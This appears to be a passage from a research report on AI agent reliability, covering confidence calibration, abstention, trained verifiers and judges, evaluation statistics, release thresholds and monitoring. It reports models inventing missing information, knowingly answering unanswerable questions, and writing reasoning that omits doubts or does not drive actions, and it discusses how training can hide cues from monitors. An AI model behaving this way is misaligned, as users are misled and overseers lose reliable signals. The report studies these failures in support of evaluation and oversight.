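If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. This rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

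### Confidence during an agent's run

It is less obvious what an agent's confidence should refer to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state a number from 0 to 100 with every action and treats it as the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far. The number could instead be the probability that the current step is correct, but that is hard to score because several actions may be reasonable at the same point.

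A confidence score can appear to detect mistakes during a run when it only reflects how hard the task is. If an agent starts every hard task at 40% and every easy one at 95%, its scores will rank successes above failures even if they never change during a run. Such scores would help in deciding which tasks to hand over at the start, but they would not reveal that something had just gone wrong. To test whether a score detects mistakes as they happen, researchers have to compare runs of equally difficult tasks at the same stage.

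Other methods estimate the chance of success from the record of the run instead of asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a small predictor on features of the run, such as how uncertain the model was about its wording in the first steps. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) needs no training. It splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates how likely each one is from evidence in the record, and combines the estimates. For a booking, the smaller claims might be that the agent chose the right date and that the airline confirmed the seat. Both methods are designed to judge a whole run, so they are better suited to holding back a bad result than to stopping a bad step.

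### Reasoning training and abstention

A model can also act on its uncertainty by abstaining, which includes answering "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption, or asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight.

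To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the group compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, when they should have. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. The models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer.

When the reasoning model s1.1 reasoned for longer, it answered ordinary questions more accurately, but it declined to answer about as often as before on one set of problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

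The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and the small model that judged whether an answer was an abstention agreed with people only 88% of the time. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in six families of open models. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better on the unanswerable questions, a result that came mainly from four of the six pairs.

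The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution without saying so in the answer.

If models can already detect missing information, changing how they respond to it should take little training, and two studies suggest that it does. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four small reasoning models, rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions and penalizing reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten steps of training a model on its own outputs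 repaired abstention, while the model's internal detection of missing information stayed the same.

The way developers trained these open models to reason harmed abstention, but reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this harm. The models compared had at most 70 billion parameters, and the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown. Yu, Li and colleagues also looked for evidence of a broader trade-off, in which one specific change improves reasoning and makes a model less factually reliable. None of the 58 sources they reviewed established one under matched conditions. Some studies changed the data, the rewards and the training method together, for example, while others did not measure reasoning ability separately. This lack of well-controlled comparisons leaves open whether the trade-off exists.

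### Why scoring rules reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess can't score lower than "I don't know" and may score higher.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, for an accuracy of 70%. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy is only 60%, although it makes no mistakes. A developer who chooses between versions by accuracy will choose the one that guesses. If a right answer earns one point, a mistake loses one and an abstention scores zero, the guessing version scores 40 and the cautious one 60.

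On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors, though its accuracy was slightly lower. Both are reasoning models, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tested the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so it appeared to make the models worse. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty.

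Without the safeguard, all four models were badly overconfident. Kalai and colleagues found that the models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, so a model that never answered would have done better. By the threshold rule, a negative score at a penalty of nine means more than a tenth of the answers were wrong. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough.

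The experiment shows that scoring affects which method looks better, but it doesn't show how much less models would guess if benchmarks changed. There is some evidence that training rewards also encourage guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 and found that it got worse at abstaining in the last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct.

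### How often written reasoning is sound

Reasoning models often write down doubts that their answers omit, so their reasoning could be a useful warning of mistakes. How useful it is depends on whether the reasoning is sound, meaning its facts and logic are correct, and faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested soundness in Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5. From camera images, the model writes a short justification, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. They collected 150 pairs of justifications and planned paths in simulated scenes built from real drives. They counted a justification as sound if the scene supported its claims, the maneuver was safe, and the claims justified the maneuver.

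Of the 150 texts, 100 met all three criteria. Of the 50 that failed, 43 described something that the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. Texts about routine driving were sound more often than those about difficult maneuvers, at 61 of 75 for keeping in lane and 16 of 42 for changing lanes. The group chose scenes for variety, so the two-thirds pass rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving. One annotator labeled most of the texts alone, although a second agreed on nine of the ten that both labeled.

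Even when the text was sound, the planned path did not match it in 26 of 100 cases. A mismatch was a useful warning, since 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The group then had language models look for mismatches. With only the path's coordinates, the models scored 0.56 to 0.62 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of mismatches caught. They scored 0.65 to 0.82 when also given the path's position relative to the lane, though false alarms were still common. The added information helped them tell a car following a bend from one changing lanes.

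Unsound reasoning can lead to a correct answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), Advani reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. One example calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, then gives the product as 12. The product is 16, but 15% of 80 is indeed 12.

This range probably overstates the problem for current reasoning models. The three models tested are older, with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no reasoning training. Three judge models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani called the reasoning flawed if the average was below 0.8, so one wrong step in four was enough. Still, with these models, a check that rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would reject at least half of the correct answers.

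### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the result changes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum describe one such test, VLADriveBench, which altered the written reasoning of driving models in a simulator. Changing Alpamayo 1.5's text changed how it drove. The text of another model, ORION, had no influence on its driving, so monitoring that text would not reveal why the car turned.

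A model's written reasoning can also influence its output only partly. Alpamayo's text affects its driving, yet about a quarter of its sound texts didn't match the path. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a model often reached the right answer without mentioning an error that researchers had inserted into its reasoning, so something other than the written steps must have contributed.

Training can make the reasoning less informative too. Yu, Li and colleagues cite evidence that penalizing long reasoning can remove the cues a monitor relies on, without much loss in the model's accuracy. Many providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

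A mistake may be detectable without the reasoning. In one example from the survey, a model was asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It wrote that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29 instead of 1, made three similar slips, and arrived at 27. Its answer agreed with its reasoning, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong. A calculator gives 3, which is enough to reject the answer. The full reasoning is needed only to find where the calculation went wrong.

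### Exact checks, trained verifiers and judges

The calculator is an exact check, the most trustworthy kind of verifier. Proof checkers are the strictest of these, since they accept a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. However, the formal statement may not match the one people cared about. Yu, Li and colleagues note that software which translates mathematics into formal language sometimes corrects a faulty statement without flagging the change, so the proof is valid for a different claim. Software tests are exact only for the cases they include. EvalPlus, a stricter set of tests for code, rejected programs that had passed weaker tests.

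Trained verifiers are models that learn from examples labeled correct or incorrect, so their accuracy depends on the quality of the labels and on how closely new work resembles the examples. Advani trained one that flags flawed reasoning in 5 to 10 milliseconds with an F1 of 0.86, but it learned from the judge models' labels and may have learned their mistakes too.

The least dependable option is a general model given only a prompt to judge the agent's work. It is also the easiest to set up, so it is tempting for office work that has no exact check. If the judge and the agent come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes, and the judge's approval is then weak evidence that the work is correct.

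### How well judges find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges against the step-by-step human labels in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They gave each model the task and the complete record of a run and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. On runs that contained a mistake, the best scores were 26.8% for software repairs, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% for terminal tasks, from GPT-5.5.

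The table shows the four commercial judges. The last column follows from the published precision and recall and the number of runs:

| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Flawed software runs flagged | Correct software runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
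| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

The judges often came close to the first mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 48.7% of the flawed software runs, which may be enough for an engineer who will read that part of the record anyway. On biological data analysis, where runs averaged about ten steps, it found the exact step 63.2% of the time. Shorter runs are easier to search, but the human annotators had also seen a language model's suggestions for these runs, which could have brought their labels closer to the judges' answers.

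Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at telling whether a run contains a mistake than at finding it. The judges' F1 scores support this less than they seem to. About half of the software runs were flawed, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.68. Only GPT-5.5 beat that, with 0.70. On terminal tasks, where three quarters of the runs were flawed, flagging every run would give 0.86, and the best judge scored 0.88.

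The judges had access to everything that happened after the mistake, an advantage that a checker working during the run lacks. However, newer models than these are now available and may do better.

### What Scout added

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own verifier, Scout, from an open reasoning model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 1,904 labeled runs with written explanations, then on the same runs with rewards for matching the human labels.

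The task is hard to learn because most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier can earn credit under a simple reward by approving everything. For flawed runs, the group based most of the reward on the share of correct steps Scout recognized multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. Approving every step or rejecting every step therefore scores zero on this part of the reward, whereas averaging the two shares would have given half marks for approving everything. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether Scout's overall verdict was right.

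According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, and it can still find them in biology, which it never saw in training. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
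| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

Scout's seemingly large gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and it required five attempts per task. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about 12 tasks out of 500, where most tasks got three attempts. Scout probably helped more on Terminal-Bench because most of its training runs were terminal tasks.

Choosing among finished runs is easier than intervening in one that is under way. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could warn an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but they didn't test this when they measured selection among finished runs. A warning may not be enough, since terminal agents that noticed their own mistakes recovered only slightly more often than those that didn't.

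### Why most alarms can be false

A checker that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs fail, and a checker catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 fail and the checker flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 good runs, so only 160 of its 650 alarms, about a quarter, are correct.

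In general, if a share f of runs fail, and the checker catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share w of good runs, the share of alarms that are right is

cf / (cf + w(1 − f))

The checker is still worth having. Staff who review its 650 alarms find a failure in one out of four, compared with one in 50 if they pick runs at random. But it misses 40 failures, and staff who find three false alarms for every real one may stop taking the alarms seriously.

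Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more failures. If the checker caught every failure, 29% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 80% but wrongly flagged half as many good runs, 40% would be right. A smaller share of alarms is right when the agent improves. The same checker would be right in 64% of its alarms if 10% of runs failed, but in only 14% if 1% did.

The commercial judges would do far worse than this hypothetical checker. If their results on software repairs carried over to an agent that fails 2% of the time, GPT-5.5 would flag more than half of all runs, and 3% of its flags would be correct. About 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's flags would be correct, and it would miss two thirds of the failures.

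A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If an independent checker with the same 80% and 5% rates reviewed the 650 flagged runs, it would confirm 128 real failures and about 25 false alarms, so 84% of the remaining alarms would be right. However, the two checkers together would catch only 64% of failures. If both make the same mistakes, the second removes fewer false alarms. A first check that takes little compute, followed by an exact test or a person, is therefore safer than two similar checkers.

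Checking every step multiplies the false alarms again. Software and terminal runs average about 30 steps. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt 79% of good 30-step runs at least once. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one correct step in 500. It may be better to check only the steps that can't be undone. For example, a refund agent might spend 29 steps looking up orders and reading policies, then pay out on the last. Checking only the payment would interrupt 5% of good runs, and the check would still happen before the money is sent.

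## Testing a system before release

To predict how many of a checker's alarms will be right and how many staff it needs to review them, a company must know how often the agent fails. Before release, it can only estimate this failure rate from a test. More tasks and runs make the estimate more precise, but it applies to customers only if the test resembles live use.

### How precise a score is

Suppose an agent takes a test of 100 tasks. It always solves half of them and solves each of the others 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 80%. Testers who run each task once will often see a different score, because the agent may solve more or fewer than 30 of the 50 uncertain tasks. The 100 tasks may also be easier or harder than customers' requests.

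The standard error measures the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual method from other experimental sciences to language models. With N tasks and K runs of each task,

standard error = √((B + W/K) / N)

B is the variance of the success rate across tasks. Here the success rate is 1 for half the tasks and 0.6 for the other half. Each is 0.2 from the average of 0.8, so B is 0.2², or 0.04. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a task with success rate p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 for the tasks the agent always solves and 0.24 for the others, so W is 0.12.

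| Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 0 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 80% from single runs has an interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Repeating the tasks reduces only W/K, so the standard error in the middle column never falls below 2.0 points unless more tasks are added.

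*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know its generalized accuracy, since customers' questions won't be the ones on the test.

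A set of 500 runs gives the most precise estimate of generalized accuracy when each run uses a different task. The standard error in this example is then 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for 100 tasks run five times each. But someone has to write each new task and check its answer, while a repeat needs only computing time. Only repeats can also show which tasks the system gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

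How much repeated runs help depends on the agent and the tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their results varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on each question when judging whether arguments were logically valid, so repeated runs would help more with that set.

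*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times each in two sessions. In the first session, 103 of 512 runs succeeded, and in the second, 97 did. Over all eight attempts, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. Differences between runs of the same task made up only 34% of the variance. Based on these figures, the standard error of the estimated success rate on new tasks would be about 3.5 percentage points with one run per task, 3.0 with four, and at least 2.9 however many runs were added. Repeats would help even less with OpenAI's Astra, whose results in *cua-speedrun* hardly varied between runs. They could lower the standard error of its success rate only from about 4.7 points to 4.6.

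Testers can easily overstate a score's precision by treating repeated runs or related tasks as independent. Five tasks run three times each provide only five independent observations of how an agent handles tasks, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* averages the three repeats before any comparison. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that the correct standard error for one model was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Twenty test requests from the same customer may likewise provide only as much information as a few from different customers.

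Setting the temperature to 0, where the model allows it, doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so W falls to 0 but B triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeating the questions no longer reduces any of it. The setting can also change the agent being tested. With one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues measured 31.4% accuracy for the coding model DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

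### Comparing two versions

Most release decisions are comparisons, such as whether to replace the current version with a new one. If both versions attempt the same tasks, testers can subtract one version's score from the other's on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, so the effect of its difficulty mostly cancels out. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible because it gains precision without extra runs.

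Suppose the agent above has a successor that also solves the easy half every time but solves the hard half 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 85%, a lead of 5 points. The standard error of the measured lead is:

| Runs per task | Different 100 tasks for each version | Same 100 tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |

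Testing two versions on the same tasks helps only a little if each version runs each task once, because this pairing removes the differences between tasks but not the random variation between runs. Repeating the runs reduces that variation. Pairing and repeating together work much better than either alone, at least when the same tasks are hard for both versions.

Testers can work out in advance how large a test they need. Miller's formula for a paired test is

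N = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two success rates, and W₁ and W₂ are the run-to-run variances of the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. In the example, 100 tasks need eight runs each per version. In one of Miller's own examples, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with single runs and 7.5 points with ten runs per question. Many announced improvements are smaller than that.

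The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers fit a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, with each version run that many times. The group's agents averaged about 430,000 tokens per task, so comparing two versions would take about 3.8 billion tokens for the 2-point gain and 15 billion for the 1-point gain. Even a real 1-point gain on the benchmark's 500 tasks might not carry over to other tasks.

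Small tests can also show a lead based on very little evidence. In one comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration led another by 0.054 overall, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. The scoring program reported three decimal places, but nobody had repeated the runs, so the comparison couldn't show whether the lead would recur.

Comparing many versions also risks finding differences that aren't real. Ten equally good versions form 45 pairs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about two of those pairs will appear to differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a free program that widens the intervals to allow for this and marks versions that are statistically tied. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) bases the number of runs on r, the share of variance in single-run scores that reflects real differences between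 configurations. Raising that share to 80% in the averaged scores takes 4(1 − r)/r runs per configuration, which is four runs if r is 50% and 16 if it is 20%.

### How many clean runs show that failures are rare

A different calculation applies when an agent hardly ever fails. Suppose it completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance satisfies

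(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to demonstrate a 99.9% success rate from about 3,000 to about 4,700. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, while one at 99.99% has a 74% chance. A company that wants to demonstrate 99.9% will therefore usually need an agent closer to 99.99%, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

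The runs must be independent samples of what customers will ask. Running 100 tasks 30 times each produces 3,000 runs, but mainly shows that the agent can do those 100 tasks. If the agent always fails on some kind of request, repeating other tasks won't reveal it, and passing 100 different tasks can rule out such a failure only for kinds that make up more than about 3% of requests. The predictable refund agent could pass all 3,000 runs if none of the tasks included an order in a foreign currency.

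If the grader catches only a share c of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(cn), so demonstrating 99.9% reliability with a grader that catches 80% takes 3,750 clean runs. Checking 3,000 runs by hand at two minutes each takes 100 hours. That is reasonable for a system that will handle thousands of requests a day, but repeating it for every prompt change is much harder to justify.

### Choosing the tasks

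None of these formulas can correct for a test that leaves out what customers do. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from a network of evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to match the wording, style of interaction and difficulty of real use as far as practical. It covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for most questions specific to agents.

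Testers can vary the request at little expense. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that other testers adopt the repeated runs and disturbances that Rabanser and colleagues used. Adding five paraphrases, one changed format and one run with tool faults to five ordinary runs brings each task to 12 runs. Testers could instead word the request differently in each of the original five runs. This takes almost no extra work and gives a more realistic average, but it doesn't show whether a failure came from the wording or from chance. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the same university, suggests benchmarks that generate such variations automatically.

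Answer keys need more checking as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 99% of 1,000 tasks right, but 20 of the answer keys are wrong. The grader may record about 30 failures, of which only ten are real. Answer-key errors distorted the confidence scores even on τ-bench, where agents were far less accurate. Having experts check every answer is expensive, so testers can start with the tasks that strong agents fail every time. They can also use the generalized linear mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend, which estimates the difficulty of each question from the results of many models, and look for unexpectedly hard questions, which may be faulty.

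If the grader is a language model, NAAIMES advises comparing its grades with human judgments on a representative sample. Podivilov and colleagues did this only informally for AgentLens, in small internal trials. Their judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but they don't treat the result as conclusive.

One team's benchmark is a good example of taking tasks from real use. The team asked programmers to describe work they had done that day or the day before, and gave more weight to recent tasks. It also summarized and anonymized conversations from users who had agreed to share them, grouped the summaries by features such as programming language and type of task, and looked for large groups that the benchmark didn't yet cover. For each one, a programmer built a similar task around a public project. The benchmark is small enough to run every night, so the team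 can catch changes that make the product worse. But looking for large groups will tend to miss unusual requests, and those may be where the agent fails.

### Replaying real traffic

A company that already has a system in use can test its successor on a random sample of saved requests. The sample will include, in roughly their real proportions, the missing order numbers and contradictory instructions that test writers tend to leave out. A type of request that makes up 1% of traffic will appear only about ten times in a sample of 1,000. If mistakes on that type are expensive, the company can test 200 such requests and weight the results back to 1% when it calculates the overall score.

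Replaying saved requests works best when the system answers each one in a single step. An agent may look up something that its predecessor didn't, so there is no saved result to return. The company then has to supply a copy of the database as it was at the time, or a simulation. Conversations have the same problem, because the customer's second message was a response to the old agent's question. A simulated customer can continue the conversation, but the test then no longer uses only recorded messages.

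The old system's answers can be wrong, but comparing them with the new system's shows where the two differ. If they disagree on 5% of 10,000 saved requests, staff can read those 500 cases and decide which system was right. They will miss cases where both systems give the same wrong answer, so they also need to read a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

The company can test the new version on current requests instead of saved ones by running it alongside the old version. Both receive each request, but only the old version's answer reaches the customer, and the harness blocks any action by the new version that would change something. This roughly doubles the computing cost during the test. It also leaves part of the work untested. For example, a refund agent that can't issue refunds never has to handle what happens after one.

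### Testing the configuration that will ship

Testers may choose the right tasks but run them on a different system from the one customers will use. The harness alone can change which tasks a model solves. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on their own, without tools, and then in each of three open harnesses. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks, but one of the three, ZeroClaw, raised Gemma's scores on all five.

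More individual answers changed than the totals showed. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, each harness let Qwen solve 8 to 13 questions that it had missed on its own, and made it fail 18 to 36 that it had solved. A company that tested the model alone and then added a harness would have a poor idea of which requests the system would answer correctly.

Small changes to a system have had mixed effects. When Zhou and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.6 without tool descriptions in one harness, it solved contest problems in 116 of 120 attempts, up from 104, but it failed every attempt at one problem it had sometimes solved before. Giving agents written guidance on how to approach problems raised average accuracy in only two of 16 comparisons. A prompt edit or a new tool is therefore enough reason to rerun at least part of the test.

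Commercial products add layers that the provider's customers can't see. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses the model. They sent GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions about social bias and safety from two benchmarks through both the website and the API, with and without web search, three times each. Without search, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and made the website more accurate than the API on one benchmark. The model refused to answer some questions in one setting but answered them in another.

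Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 points between the website and the API, and the study covers one model used without an account. The researchers can't identify which hidden layer caused the differences because they deliberately left each product as it was, but comparing unmodified products is what matters for a release decision.

Companies may dispute a test's results if it doesn't use the public version of their product. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) described a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, in which about one in three of Claude's October answers on voting logistics was wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface. Meta made a similar objection to an earlier test of election answers,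 reported by VOA, in which researchers had used an API instead of the public Meta AI product.

Testers can settle these reasonable objections by sending the same questions through both interfaces. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 33% to 23%, they would need about 310 questions per interface. A paired comparison would need fewer if the same questions are hard on both. The argument also applies to companies that test their own products through an API and then release them with search, saved memories or a content filter switched on.

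### Thresholds for release

A test affects a release only if someone has decided which results are good enough. Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends minimum levels of consistency and safety for systems going into production, with higher levels for more autonomous systems. It accepts moderate dependability in coding assistants whose work people review, but considers 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for a system that acts alone. Princeton University's comment cites aviation as a model because it sets stricter limits on more harmful failures.

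Suppose a company accepts one harmful mistake per 1,000 requests. If a clerk reviews every reply an AI agent drafts and catches nine in ten mistakes, the agent needs a success rate of 99%, which takes about 300 runs without a mistake to demonstrate. If the agent sends replies without review, it needs a success rate of 99.9%, which takes about 3,000. The first calculation assumes the clerk does catch nine in ten mistakes, so the company should also test the clerk by inserting known mistakes into the drafts.

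The threshold should apply to the lower end of the score's confidence interval rather than to the score itself. An agent that scores 84% on 100 single runs has a lower limit of about 78% (with 95% confidence), so it hasn't been shown to meet an 80% threshold. If a company looked only at the score, an agent whose true success rate was exactly at the threshold would pass about half the time.

Cost is the most obvious objection to such rules. Small companies and outside evaluators may be unable to pay for thousands of runs, and NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Present benchmarks are also too small to certify much. An agent that solved all 26 verified airline tasks in τ-bench every time could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks. A company can reduce the cost by limiting what the agent may do, such as letting it issue only small refunds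 until it has a longer record.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to game the test. In the 100-task example, a developer who ran the whole test ten times and reported the best score would gain about 5 points on average without changing the agent. Choosing the best of ten equally good versions has the same effect. Training on the test questions can raise scores much further. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private, which helps against training but not against repeated attempts. The rules should therefore also fix the number of attempts in advance and require developers to report them all.

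The hardest objection to answer is that the test tasks may not represent the system's real work. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading favors abilities that a program can score easily, which may not be the ones the company cares about. Repeating the tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't solve this problem. To find out which tests predict live performance, researchers would have to test several systems in different ways, release them, and compare each prediction with the failure rate in a random sample of real requests. None of the studies above did this. Podivilov and colleagues came closest when they compared their quality index with the impressions that developers had formed from the benchmark's reports. The rankings mostly agreed, but those impressions came from the same test runs as the scores.

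## Monitoring a system after release

After release, an agent receives a steady supply of real requests, which its tests lacked. These requests come without known correct answers, so a wrong reply can look just like a right one until someone checks it. The system also keeps changing, so a failure rate measured in January may no longer hold in March.

### How a released system drifts

Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's behavior or in the conditions it meets. It can happen even if nobody changes the model, prompt or tools. Suppose orders in foreign currencies rise from 10% to 15% of refund requests over the holidays. The predictable refund agent, which always fails on these orders, drops from 90% accuracy to 85%. At 10,000 requests a day, it fails 1,500 times instead of 1,000.

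Tools change too, for example when a supplier renames a field in its database. The model behind the agent may also start behaving differently, even under the same name, if the provider has moved it to other hardware or updated the software that runs it. Most companies make changes of their own, such as editing prompts.

Developers can narrow down the cause of a rise in failures by sending a fixed set of tasks through the live system every day. If the score on those tasks holds steady while live failures increase, the requests have probably changed. If the score falls as well, the cause is more likely the model, the harness or a tool. Small declines are hard to detect because even an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run.

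### What to record

A company needs the trajectory of each run, along with the versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools that produced it. Without the versions, staff may see that failures rose on Tuesday but not what changed on Tuesday. Costs, staff overrides and customer complaints take less work to use because nobody has to grade anything. All of these records have gaps:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
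|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | The step where a run went wrong | A wrong result that nothing in the run contradicted |
| Versions | The change that came just before a decline | Changes that the provider didn't announce |
| Costs and running times | Loops, repeated retries, slow tools | A quick and confident wrong answer |
| Overrides by staff | Mistakes that a reviewer caught | Mistakes that the reviewer missed too |
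| Complaints | Failures that nobody thought to test for | Mistakes that customers don't notice, or that benefit them |

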